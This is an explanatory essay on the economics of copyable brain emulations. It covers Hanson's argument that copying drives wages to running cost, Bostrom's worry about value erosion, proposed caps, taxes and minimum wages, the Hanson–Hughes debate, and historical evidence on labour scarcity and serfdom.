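# Proposals for limiting competition among minds that can be copied

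## Why cheap copying pushes wages down to running cost

A brain emulation, or "em", is a hypothetical piece of software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. The idea interests economists because a worker who was software would be cheap to copy. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that such copying would drive wages down to roughly the price of the computers the workers run on. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added the worry that competition among copies might gradually eliminate minds that spend any of their time on love, play or art. Proposed remedies range from quotas on copies and minimum wages to a single world authority, though some writers argue that the competition needs no remedy.

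### What an emulation is

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, writes that emulating a brain would require three technologies: fast parallel computers, a scanner that records brain tissue at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of internal state. Engineers would scan a brain, fit a model to each cell, connect the models in the pattern of the original, and run the result. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer who knows the language can port code without understanding what it does, and engineers could likewise run a whole mind while knowing very little about how it is organised. Whether an emulation would feel anything is disputed, but the wage argument requires only that it do the job as well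 as the original person.

The most important property of emulated minds is that they can be copied. Each human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of an emulated lawyer is a trained adult from the start. It has all the original's memories and habits, and the two minds diverge only after the copy is made.

Emulations can also run at different speeds. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An emulation at a thousand times human speed lives a thousand years of subjective time (time as the emulation itself experiences it) in one calendar year, and costs about a thousand times as much to run. The hardware cost of a subjective year is therefore about the same at any speed in this range, so a worker cannot reduce it by thinking faster.

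Finally, an emulation can be stored. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An employer could keep a trained worker on file and start a fresh copy whenever work came in. This allows for what might be called a task copy, which is made for one short job and then ended or stored. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson calculated that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen. He expects most workers to be short-lived copies. An emulation that wanted time off would have to compete for work with these less expensive copies of itself.

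### The wage argument, step by step

Hanson's 1994 essay uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends largely on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she might agree even to a copy that starts life in debt for its own hardware, since it could repay the loan out of the surplus. Copies could therefore be funded by lenders who expect to be repaid, without a rich patron.

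Each new lawyer makes the next one a little less valuable. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which applies similar reasoning to artificial workers, gives the standard explanation, which is that if the number of workers grows much faster than the buildings, machines and other capital they work with, each additional worker adds less to output, and pay falls. But another copy is still worth making until the wage falls to the lowest level that any capable lawyer of this kind will accept.

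Even if most emulated lawyers found this repugnant and refused to copy themselves, it would make little difference. A handful who accepted the reasoning could copy themselves until they filled the market. Many of the others would then be out of work, even though the profession as a whole had grown. Hanson adds in a footnote that the willing few must be numerous enough that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages up. Trades in which no emulation has any experience would offer little protection, because a copy could also borrow money to learn the trade.

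Hanson described two possible floors for wages. The first depends on emulations' values, because copying stops when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is subsistence, where any cheaper way of living would reduce a worker's output so much that it could no longer afford even that. He expected wages to fall from the first floor to the second, or close to it. Copies inherit their original's attitudes far more reliably than children inherit their parents', so the emulations willing to work for the least would soon make up most of the population. Investors would speed this up by seeking them out as the best credit risks.

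By the time of *The Age of Em* the claim had numbers attached. Once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, Hanson estimates, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. While writing the book he had given io9 the formula behind this:

wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

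Running cost is the cost of renting the hardware, power and bandwidth for one emulation. The training cost per emulation shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If it costs $1 million to turn an emulation into a good tax lawyer and a million copies go to work, each has to earn back one dollar over its career. The premium is the extra payoff needed to bring a second productive emulation into the trade, since a lone supplier would face no competition.

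Copying removes the wage premium for rare talent. A brilliant surgeon earns more than an average one today because brilliant surgeons are scarce, but once anyone can copy the best surgeon, the best will be no scarcer than the average. A 2016 review on Econlib quotes the passage where Hanson draws this conclusion, and his remark that an economy of emulations would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours because lawyers would no longer cost more. The review describes some of the book's claims as ranging from speculative to insane, but it accepts the wage mechanism.

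The wage floor can also fall. In an earlier growth model, presented in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson found that intelligent machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive at the jobs they keep. Once machines take over enough jobs in the model, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. A worker whose pay tracks the rent on a computer earns less each time computers improve, although its expenses fall too.

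It is unclear how close to running cost wages would settle. The blog Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book, asked whether "near subsistence" means 50 per cent above running cost or 1 per cent, and took Hanson to be hinting at 50. The review considered the difference important, and it is, because an emulation earning 50 per cent more than it needs can save, rest and survive a bad month, while one with a 1 per cent margin can do very little of that. The factor of four allows an even wider margin.

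A larger doubt concerns Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive while other artificial intelligence was still less than halfway to human ability, which would leave plenty of demand for human-like labour. AI progress since 2016 has made that assumption harder to rely on. If other capable machines came first, emulations would compete with them as well as with one another, which would be another reason for low wages.

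### A worked example

Suppose running one emulation for a subjective year costs $10, and demand for labour has an elasticity of 2, so halving the wage quadruples the number of workers employers want to hire. Both figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The example leaves out training and the premium, and assumes employers would hire a million copies at $10.

| Yearly wage | Copies employed | Total wages | Surplus per copy over running cost |
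|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 62,500 | $2.5 million | $30 |
| $20 | 250,000 | $5 million | $10 |
| $10 | 1,000,000 | $10 million | $0 |

Under free copying, anyone may make and run another copy whenever its wage exceeds its running cost. When 62,500 copies are at work, running one more costs $10 and brings in nearly $40, so people add copies. At 250,000 copies the wage has halved to $20, but a new copy still earns $10 more than it costs. The expansion ends only at a million copies, when the wage has fallen to $10, the subsistence wage. Any pay above $10 is a scarcity rent, which lasts only as long as something keeps copies scarce.

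As the wage per copy falls from $40 to $10 in this example, total wages rise fourfold, because employment grows faster than pay shrinks. This happens whenever the elasticity is above 1. It fits Hanson's forecast that the fraction of world income going to wages would increase even as individual wages collapsed. Holding wages up also reduces the number of copies that run. If the wage is kept at $20, 750,000 copies who would have had work at $10 do not run.

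### Why human wages escaped

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages sink to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Wages rose over the next two centuries instead, which is the obvious reason to distrust the argument when it is applied to minds that can be copied. Bostrom (2004) explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* why wages may not rise in that case. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and human populations grow slowly for two reasons. A couple can produce only about one child a year, and each child takes some fifteen years to mature. Most people in rich countries also want far fewer children than they could support, because evolution gave them a desire for sex and for looking after children but no great desire for descendants as such.

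Emulations would immediately remove the first brake, slow reproduction. A copy needs no gestation or childhood, so Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of such a population at "days or less". The world economy has lately doubled about every fifteen years. If it kept growing at that rate while emulations doubled weekly, then after ten weeks about a thousand times as many emulations would share an economy less than 1 per cent larger. The second brake, the modest wish for offspring, would last only while all emulations shared it, because any that wanted more offspring would soon outnumber the rest.

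Copies need machines to run on, which slows the population explosion but doesn't change its outcome. In Hanson's essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015), the population grows only as fast as factories can make the hardware. The economy would still grow very fast, perhaps doubling in a month or a week, because it would no longer be held back by the slow supply of skilled workers, as industry is today. But that shortage also keeps wages up, since machines in a human economy accumulate faster than people to operate them. When factories can make workers as quickly as machines, output can double every month without raising each worker's pay.

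### Poverty and value erosion

Two different harms could follow, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

The more obvious concern is poverty. An emulation that earns $10 a year and costs $10 a year to run has nothing to spare, and if it runs out of money it faces what Hanson called eviction from its own brain and body. Its life need not involve hunger, pain or squalor, since virtual comforts are cheap, but people disagree about whether such a life is good. Biological humans could not live on wages at all, because their food and housing cost far more than an emulation's hardware. Those who own shares or land might do very well out of the boom, but Hanson told io9 that the rest "may or may not get charity".

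The other harm is value erosion: the gradual loss, through competition, of traits and activities that people care about for their own sake. Bostrom illustrated it with two scenarios. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and to connect modules from different people. An emulation finds that it can rent arithmetic from a specialist firm more cheaply than it can maintain its own. It then finds the same for language, and later for the management of its personal affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so standards spread, and minds that insist on doing everything themselves become less competitive. The result may be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious, which Bostrom calls, in a sense, an uninhabited society.

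In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, friendship, sport, music and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help a copied worker earn enough to cover its running cost. If constant drudgery pays better, the minds that do nothing else will multiply. Bostrom calls the minds that lose out in both scenarios eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious minds that keep pursuits they value for their own sake. They might die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and of the world's resources shrinks. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because of what they could have done with the rest of the resources.

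Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities and says he is not predicting them. He allows that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He also considers whether art and play might survive as signals of quality that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. He is sceptical, partly because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copies do not need, and partly because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have little need for such signals. Hanson's picture is milder. He assumes that engineers cannot usefully rearrange emulated minds beyond limited tweaks, which rules out the outsourcers while that assumption holds. His emulations work perhaps twelve subjective hours a day but still fall in love and keep friends. Even so, in his 1994 essay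 he expected selection to remove "frills" that did not add enough productivity to cover their cost, and leisure to survive only to the extent that it did.

Giving workers money can relieve their poverty without stopping value erosion. Take two clans, a clan being all the copies descended from one scanned person. Each has 100 members who earn a subsistence income of $10 a year, and each member then receives a further $10 a year as a gift, which lifts them above subsistence. The first clan spends its gift on music, while the second runs 100 more copies of itself and within a year is twice the size of the first. The gift has ended poverty, at least for now, but selection against music continues.

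### Where a remedy can act

Hanson presents his model as a baseline forecast of what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. The model's two main assumptions, as stated in the passage on Econlib, are that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Anyone who wants a different result has to make one of these assumptions false or intervene later in the process that pushes wages down.

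The most direct approach is to limit the number of copies. If law, a cartel or a hardware lock held the total in the example at 250,000, the wage would stay at $20 without any rule about pay. A government could instead set a minimum wage of $20, or set hours and conditions that make labour more expensive, and let employers decide how many copies to run. Or it could let the wage fall to $10 and provide other income, such as a grant, a share of capital or computing time set aside in advance, though Bostrom warns that a guaranteed income with unlimited copying would very quickly go bankrupt. None of these measures by itself stops the hardest-working minds from multiplying faster than the others, so a government worried about value erosion would have to change which minds selection favours, for instance by taxing those that have given up everything except work and subsidising those that have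 not.

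## Legal limits on the number of copies

A legal limit on copying would bind every clan, including those that would never choose to limit their own copying. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson's point that an emulation who limits its own copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth" for a few descendants. Such voluntary restraint protects one clan's savings but does not help wages.

### Reasons to regulate reproduction

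Most countries leave people free to decide how many children to have, so a limit on copying needs some justification. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a hypothetical world in which people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict how fast people reproduced, since otherwise a few people would have enormous families they couldn't support and soon bankrupt the welfare system. If such a law would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds, which could actually multiply that fast.

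Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, name three problems that easy copying would create or speed up. They call their propositions very tentative and say they are not ready to endorse them officially.

The case for a limit is clearest in elections, where anyone who could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause could win any vote that counts each person equally. If those minds also worked for a living, they would cover their own running costs, and the extra votes would cost their maker nothing. A democracy would therefore have to change the rule of one person, one vote, or regulate the creation of such minds. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggested that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their own voting power with their copies. A person who made 999 copies would then share one vote with them and gain no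 influence by copying.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that a state might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to make such copying less attractive and contain its effects. They propose the principle that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence, but they think practical reasons can still justify unequal treatment in law. The measure would deter a party that wanted votes, but it would do little to deter an employer that wanted cheap labour. It would also penalise copies who had no say in their own creation.

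Unlimited copying would also quickly bankrupt a universal safety net, such as a basic income. Shulman and Bostrom worried that an equal stipend for humans and digital minds would sink too low for a human to live on. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, replies that welfare states already pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people call that unfair discrimination. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. That seems right, but a limit on copying would still be needed, because the total cost rises with every copy entitled to any benefit.

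Human parents usually care about their children, but a firm or state that orders ten thousand copies of a mind may care only about the copies' output. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of bad treatment or because of their own makeup.

A state could deal with all three problems by changing the voting rule, requiring creators to fund their copies, and inspecting the lives that copies lead. These measures could still leave wages at $10, so someone who wants a cap to raise pay needs a further reason, such as a concern with poverty or value erosion.

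### Five forms of limit

The simplest limit is a fixed cap. The state sets a maximum number of running copies, such as 250,000, and refuses to register more. It still has to decide who may make them, perhaps by lottery or waiting list, but neither method reliably gives permission to the people who would make the most use of it.

Tradable permits would solve that problem. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproductive permits that a state allocates by quota. If holders could sell their permits, a hospital that urgently needed another surgeon could buy a permit from a law firm that could do without another tax lawyer, and the total would stay at 250,000.

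A tax fixes the price of copying and lets the number of copies vary. Hanson advised in 1994 that politicians under pressure to act should tax emulations and their copies instead of forbidding them. In the worked example, a yearly tax of $10 per copy raises the cost of a worker to $20 and has the same effect as a cap of 250,000. The two measures have different effects when demand changes. If employers came to want four times as many workers at every wage, the cap would push the wage up to $40, while the tax would hold it at $20 and let the number of copies rise to a million. In an economy that doubled every month, a fixed cap would become extremely restrictive within a year unless the state kept revising it.

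A licence could depend on the new mind's prospects. The applicant might have to show that the copy would have work and fair treatment, or post a bond large enough to meet its needs, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Suppose the bond is $100, enough for ten years' running cost, and the creator loses $5 a year in investment returns by tying up the money. Each copy then costs $15 a year, including $10 in running costs, and about 444,000 copies run. The licence limits numbers only as a side effect, but unlike a cap, it addresses bad lives directly.

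Finally, the law could forbid anyone to copy a person without that person's consent. This would protect people against theft, which Hanson warned could let pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. But a consent rule would not keep wages up, because the few people willing to be copied could still be copied many times. Bostrom and Shulman object that one unusually compliant person could consent repeatedly and become an enormous exploited underclass, and that someone might engineer a mind to consent.

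The blog post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* extends this objection. It argues that human ideas of consent and exploitation depend on drives that evolution gave us, and that whoever selects a mind's motives also determines what it will consent to. The criticism applies mainly to minds built from scratch. Emulations start with human drives, so their consent means more, at least until people learn to edit those drives.

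### What a cap costs

Any limit that raises wages also prevents some useful work. The worked example makes it possible to calculate how much. The elasticity of demand is 2 and employers hire a million copies at $10, so the number they hire at a yearly wage of w dollars is

N = 100,000,000 ÷ w²

The same relation, turned round, gives the value of the nth copy to whoever employs it:

value of the nth copy = 10,000 ÷ √n

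The 10,000th copy is worth $100 a year, the 250,000th is worth $20 and the millionth is worth $10. Each costs $10 to run, so the surplus from a copy is its value minus $10. Adding this up over all N copies gives

total surplus = ∫₀ᴺ (10,000/√n − 10) dn = 20,000√N − 10N

The surplus is $10 million with a million copies ($20 million minus $10 million), $7.5 million with 250,000 copies ($10 million minus $2.5 million), and $1.9 million with 10,000 copies ($2 million minus $100,000).

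| Yearly wage | Copies | Gain to employers and customers | Scarcity rent | Total surplus | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000,000 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | none |
| $20 | 250,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | 25% |
| $100 | 10,000 | $1 million | $0.9 million | $1.9 million | 81% |

A cap that doubles the wage removes three quarters of the copies but only a quarter of the surplus, because the missing copies are the ones employers valued least. A cap that raises the wage tenfold removes 99 per cent of the copies, including some whose work employers valued highly. In general, a cap that raises the wage to w removes a share of the surplus equal to (1 − 10/w)².

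These numbers are illustrative. They depend heavily on the elasticity, and nobody knows what it would be. If it were 3, doubling the wage would leave an eighth of the copies and halve the surplus. If it were 1.5, it would leave about 35 per cent of the copies and reduce the surplus by about 12 per cent.

The calculation also counts only dollars, so it leaves out the lives of the 750,000 copies who do not run at $20 and any election or safety net that the cap protects. A dollar counts the same whether it goes to an emulation living on $10 a year or to its employer.

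### Who receives the scarcity rent

At a wage of $20, the scarcity rent is $10 per copy, or $2.5 million a year. It goes to whoever controls the right to make a copy, who may not be the worker.

Under a fixed cap, the workers could keep the rent. An emulation with one of the 250,000 places earns $20 and pays $10 to run, which leaves it $10. But many others would take the place for $10, so anyone with power over who gets copied can charge for it. A creator might agree to make a copy only if the copy starts out owing $10 a year. To keep the rent with the workers, the law would have to ban such debts as well as surplus copies.

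With tradable permits, the rent goes to the permit holder. Suppose an employer pays $20 for a year's work, of which $10 covers the worker's running cost and $10 pays for the permit. Labour costs twice as much as under free copying, but the worker is just as poor. Workers would gain only if each owned a permit outright. If the state instead gave permits to every human citizen, humans would receive income from emulations' work and emulations would stay at subsistence.

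If the state auctions the permits, or charges a tax of $10, it collects the $2.5 million. Hanson proposed giving the tax revenue to those who would otherwise lose from the arrival of emulations, though he doubted that politicians would identify them correctly. In a note he conceded that, counting per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. In the worked example, however, the copies who run take home $10 with or without the tax. Employers and their customers pay it. The 750,000 copies that are never made also lose, if people who might have existed count.

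A bond produces no comparable rent, because the extra $5 in wages only covers the cost of tying up the money. A consent rule produces none either, as long as enough people consent.

Tightening the cap below 250,000 copies reduces the total rent. At $100 each copy has $90 to spare, but there are so few copies that the total rent is only $900,000. A treasury seeking revenue would stop at $20, while emulations sure of keeping their own places would want a tighter cap.

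### The Hanson–Hughes debate

James Hughes, a bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut, thought that democracies could and should regulate emulations. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied on a mailing list in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). Much of it is about whether Hughes had read Hanson correctly, as Hanson's *Disagreement Case Study* acknowledges. Hanson said he was open to regulation and had modelled a lightly regulated world because economists usually start with one.

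Hughes argued that societies have to balance the right to reproduce against other rights, such as life and liberty. He held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying does not wrong the copies it prevents. He compared labour laws for emulations to the laws that sent children to school instead of factories. Those laws reduced the economic incentive to have children, and he accepted that his own proposals would reduce the incentive to copy.

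Hanson answered that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of creating emulations was to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. Hughes asked why human wages could then rise without population control, and pointed to safety laws and minimum wages. Hanson replied that such laws would also prevent most emulations from existing if they raised emulations' wages a lot, and Hughes agreed. The worked example supports this conclusion, since employers hire 1 per cent of the copies at a wage of $100, whatever kind of law sets the wage.

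Hanson and Hughes disagreed about how much it matters that a limit on copies would prevent vast numbers of lives, and economics cannot settle the question. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing such lives must count against the policy, though not necessarily decisively. Hughes wanted policy to make everyone who will exist as happy as possible, but saw no obligation to bring more people into existence.

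Hanson also pressed Hughes to say whom he would tax and whom he would help. The members of a large clan are the poorest people in the scenario if each copy is counted separately, but the clan may be the richest if it is counted as one unit. Hughes first answered that "rich to poor" would do, but later conceded that this was a serious problem. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

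Their last dispute was over enforcement. Hanson argued that the further regulation pushes wages above their unregulated level, the more people gain by evading it, for instance by secretly employing their own copies. He found it hard to imagine regulation holding wages above ten times that level. In his example, an unregulated wage of $1 a year gave a ceiling of $10. If a copy cost $10 a year to run, the ceiling would be $100. Hughes replied that people already break tax and labour laws, and that the remedy is better enforcement. He used speeding as an example, admitting that he did it every day. If automatic detection made speed limits cheap to enforce, voters could decide whether they really wanted them, and he thought they could make the same choice about copying. Both men concluded that the rules would have to be global.

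Hanson's argument about large wage increases is the stronger one, but his objections are weaker against a modest cap. At a wage of $20, the reward for hiding a copy is $10 a year instead of $90, and 25 per cent of the surplus is lost instead of 81 per cent.

A modest cap would still let the most driven clans fill all 250,000 places. Hanson pointed out that the law would also have to severely limit the number of copies of each individual to prevent this kind of selection. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, favoured changing the incentives. He thought a tax on rapid reproduction might encourage emulations to invest heavily in a few offspring. A flat tax of $10 would tend to encourage this, because it would double the cost of a bare $10 copy but add only 10 per cent to the cost of a mind that costs $100 a year to raise and run. Brin also warned that emulations adapted to rapid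 copying would probably consider it immoral for the computers' owners to stop them.

### What counts as a copy

A limit on copies needs a way of counting them. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Hanson leans towards treating copies as separate people, since they soon diverge. The law could likewise count every mind that runs on its own, but employers could still get around the count in several ways.

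One way around a cap on copies is to pause minds. If the cap counts only running minds, an employer allowed one mind can store a thousand trained specialists and start whichever one the next job requires. If stored minds also count, owners have a reason to delete their archives, which may amount to killing people. If the cap instead applies to the number of copies created, a copy that does one task and lasts eight hours uses up as much of the quota as a worker who lasts fifty years.

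Merging and editing minds, if they ever become possible, would make these limits even harder to enforce. Giulio Prisco, another commentator on Hanson and Hughes's debate, expected people to merge with one another and to copy and paste memories. If merged copies counted as one person, an employer could run a thousand copies between inspections and merge them before the count. An employer could also edit a hundred easygoing workers until they resembled its most productive one. The headcount would stay at a hundred, but selection would continue. A limit on the size of each clan would fail too, unless the law defined how much editing turns one person into another.

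Speed is the most serious difficulty, because running emulations faster gets around the limit without any trickery. At human speed, 250,000 emulations supply 250,000 subjective years of work in a calendar year. At four times human speed they supply a million, and the wage for a subjective year falls back to $10. A subjective year costs about the same to run at either speed. At a thousand times human speed, a thousand emulations could do all the work.

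Some jobs would be hard to speed up because they depend on machinery or customers that move at ordinary speed. Fast minds might also wear out. Hanson speculated that emulations might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. But an employer could replace the worn-out mind with a younger stored version, and the law would have to decide whether that counted as a new copy.

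A cap on total runtime avoids most of these problems. Bostrom and Shulman measure the duration of an experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. A state could use the same measure and allow 250,000 subjective years of runtime per calendar year. One emulation at four times human speed would use as much of the allowance as four at human speed. A paused mind would use nothing, and merging minds before an inspection would not restore the runtime they had already used. The state would need a way to meter runtime, perhaps through the chips.

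Runtime has drawbacks as a unit for rationing. An hour of rest uses as much of the allowance as an hour of work, so if permits at $10 per subjective year doubled the cost of running an emulation, they would also double the cost of its time off. The state could ration only working hours, but it would then have to tell work from rest inside a mind. If it rationed computing operations instead of subjective time, it would reward owners who stripped minds down to the parts that earn money. It also could not base votes on runtime, because an emulation could then get a thousand votes by renting a thousand times as much hardware. A state might have to ration labour by the subjective hour and votes by the person or the clan.

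## Minimum wages and the incentive to hide workers

With a minimum wage, a government does not have to decide what counts as a copy. The law sets a minimum price for labour, say $20 per subjective year, and employers decide how many workers to hire at that price. In the worked example they hire 250,000, the same number as under a cap of 250,000 copies. The wage has to be set per subjective year. If the law required $20 per calendar year, an employer could run each worker at twice human speed and get two subjective years of work for $20, and the worker would owe the full $20 for hardware.

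### How a wage floor differs from a cap

A cap prevents people from making surplus copies if it is imposed early enough, whereas a wage floor leaves copying legal and only forbids employing copies for less than the minimum. Suppose a million copies each work for $10 a year when a floor of $20 takes effect. Employers keep 250,000 and dismiss the other 750,000, who each still owe $10 a year for hardware and now earn nothing. Unless someone else pays, the owners of the hardware will pause or delete them. Imposing a cap at that point would be no less harsh, since the state itself would have to choose 750,000 minds to stop.

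A minimum wage may also encourage the creation of more copies than there are jobs. If a yearly lottery allocated the jobs at $20 and a copy cost $10 to run, making another copy would be profitable as long as its chance of a job was better than one in two. Half a million copies would then compete for 250,000 jobs, and the whole scarcity rent would be spent on hardware for the unemployed. Storing applicants until a job came up would be cheaper but would lengthen the queue.

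The two measures also differ when demand for labour falls. If employers wanted only a quarter as many workers as before at every wage, a cap of 250,000 would let the wage drop to $10 and everyone would keep working. A minimum wage of $20 would keep pay at that level but leave only 62,500 jobs.

An employer who owns the hardware a worker runs on could evade a minimum wage openly by paying the worker $20 and charging $20 in rent, so the government would have to regulate rents as well. Hanson was more concerned about hidden copies, a problem he had raised with Hughes. He told io9 that minimum wage laws could raise pay, though some business would be lost to other jurisdictions, but that stopping employers from hiding copies might take draconian enforcement.

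### Hanson's hidden slaves

A hidden copy might also be a captive. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, starts from a passage by the economist Paul Krugman about Russian serfdom. Krugman argues that enslaving a man is profitable only if the wage he would earn if free is well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him.

Hanson argues that a minimum wage for emulations would create an incentive to enslave them. If a copy costs $10 a year to run and free emulations earn $100, a captive copy saves its owner $90 a year. The owner could copy an ordinary emulation against its will, run it on a secret computer and torture it until it worked. Finding the captive might require continual inspection of every object that could house a computer. Hanson concludes that it would be much safer to let wages fall to near subsistence, where a slave saves its owner very little.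 The argument also counts against copy limits, because anything that keeps wages above running costs creates the same incentive.

However, an employer who wants cheap labour under a wage floor does not need to use force. At a wage of $100, the worked example has only 10,000 legal jobs, and 990,000 copies who would have worked for $10 are unemployed. Many would presumably take $11 off the books, which would save the employer $89. The main advantage of a captive on a sealed computer is that it could not report the employer, as a willing worker could, perhaps for a reward. A high wage floor would therefore probably create a black market in willing labour first, with slavery where secrecy mattered most.

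Readers of Overcoming Bias raised two more objections. One argued that low wages would not end torture. If the threat of pain makes emulations work harder, those who agree to it will outcompete those who refuse, even in a free market. If it doesn't, a slave owner has no reason to use it and can threaten to delete the copy instead. Another reader pointed out that we already call people slaves if someone will kill them when they stop working. An emulation whose landlord deletes it for missing the rent is in a similar position, although it can change employers.

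### Does scarce labour lead to slavery?

The MIT economist Evsey Domar had worked out the same reasoning decades earlier in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), beginning with Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow paid its soldiers in land, but land was plentiful and brought in nothing without peasants to work it. Many peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory in the east and south-east. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. By the middle of the seventeenth century, they were serfs. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no work cannot all exist at once.

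He also gave a rule for when it pays to keep slaves. Write P for the value of a worker's output and W for what the worker costs, with f for a free worker and s for a slave. An owner who cares only about profit will free his slaves if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

In the worked example, W_s is the $10 running cost. The last free worker hired produces just enough to cover the wage, so P_f equals W_f, and the rule reduces to P_s < $10. An owner therefore profits from a captive whenever its work is worth more than $10 a year. If free workers earn $100, a captive breaks even when it is one tenth as productive as they are. At a wage of $20 it has to be half as productive, and at $10 it has to be equally productive. This supports Hanson's claim that low wages protect against slavery, as long as captives are less productive than free workers. Domar expected slavery to become pointless once wages reached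 subsistence, though he allowed that it might linger because owners valued the prestige or found slaves more reliable.

The hypothesis does not fit western Europe well. The Black Death of 1348–49 made labour scarce, which should have strengthened serfdom, but serfdom did not return in England. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" here. He wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need fewer workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. He suggested instead that landowners could not agree on a policy, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted peasants to be able to move. The historian Michael Postan thought scarcity itself had freed the serfs, because vacant farms and town workshops gave them somewhere else to go. In eastern Europe, by contrast, serfdom grew harsher as population fell.

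Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer spends money on "guns", which stand for any means of force, and offers the worker a contract. A worker who refuses gets

ū − g

where ū is the value of the worker's best alternative and g is the harm the employer can inflict before the worker escapes. The more the employer spends on force, the worse the terms a worker will accept.

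Scarce labour raises the price of whatever the worker produces, so employers gain more from forcing people to work hard. It also improves the worker's alternatives, which makes force less profitable. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger than the second. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that plague survivors in western Europe had good alternatives, while eastern Europe had few strong towns and its landlords could sell grain at high prices to the west.

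A wage floor for emulations looks more like the eastern case. Labour is expensive at $100, but a copy that escapes its owner has no job waiting and no money for hardware, and a copy on a sealed computer may not be able to escape. The government could give copies better alternatives by promising hardware and legal status to any that escaped, but some people might then make illegal copies so that those copies could gain legal status.

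The model also has a worrying implication for Hanson. If employers have to invest in the means of force before they find workers, abundant labour encourages coercion because the investment is more likely to be used. A secret data centre would be such an investment, and cheap copying would make it easy to fill.

### Evidence from Bohemian villages

Countries differ in law and politics as well as in labour supply, so comparing them is a poor test of Domar's idea. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) instead compares villages within eighteenth-century Bohemia (now part of the Czech Republic), where serfs needed their landlord's permission to leave. A 1757 survey recorded how much work each village owed its landlord and how much land it had per household.

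Villages with more land might have differed in other ways that affected coercion, such as the kind of work the landlord needed. The researchers therefore used land per holding in 1654 to predict land per household in 1757, and estimated the effect of land on forced labour from that predicted variation. They assumed that any hidden differences between villages had affected forced labour only after 1654. They could match 5,199 villages across the two dates.

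Landlords extracted more forced labour where labour was scarcer. In villages with little land per household, 10 per cent more land raised forced human labour by almost 4 per cent. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful and was roughly zero in the most thinly settled 5 per cent of villages. It was at least two and a half times as strong when the count included the draught animals serfs had to bring, perhaps because a landlord could easily see whether a serf had brought an ox. *Was Domar Right?*, an earlier version of the study by Klein and Ogilvie, covered 11,349 villages and also found that scarcity increased coercion.

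Towns did little to help these serfs. Forced labour tended to be greater where towns outside a landlord's estate were larger or nearer, possibly because those towns gave landlords opportunities and barred serfs from town trades. Klein and colleagues are reluctant to treat that association as causal.

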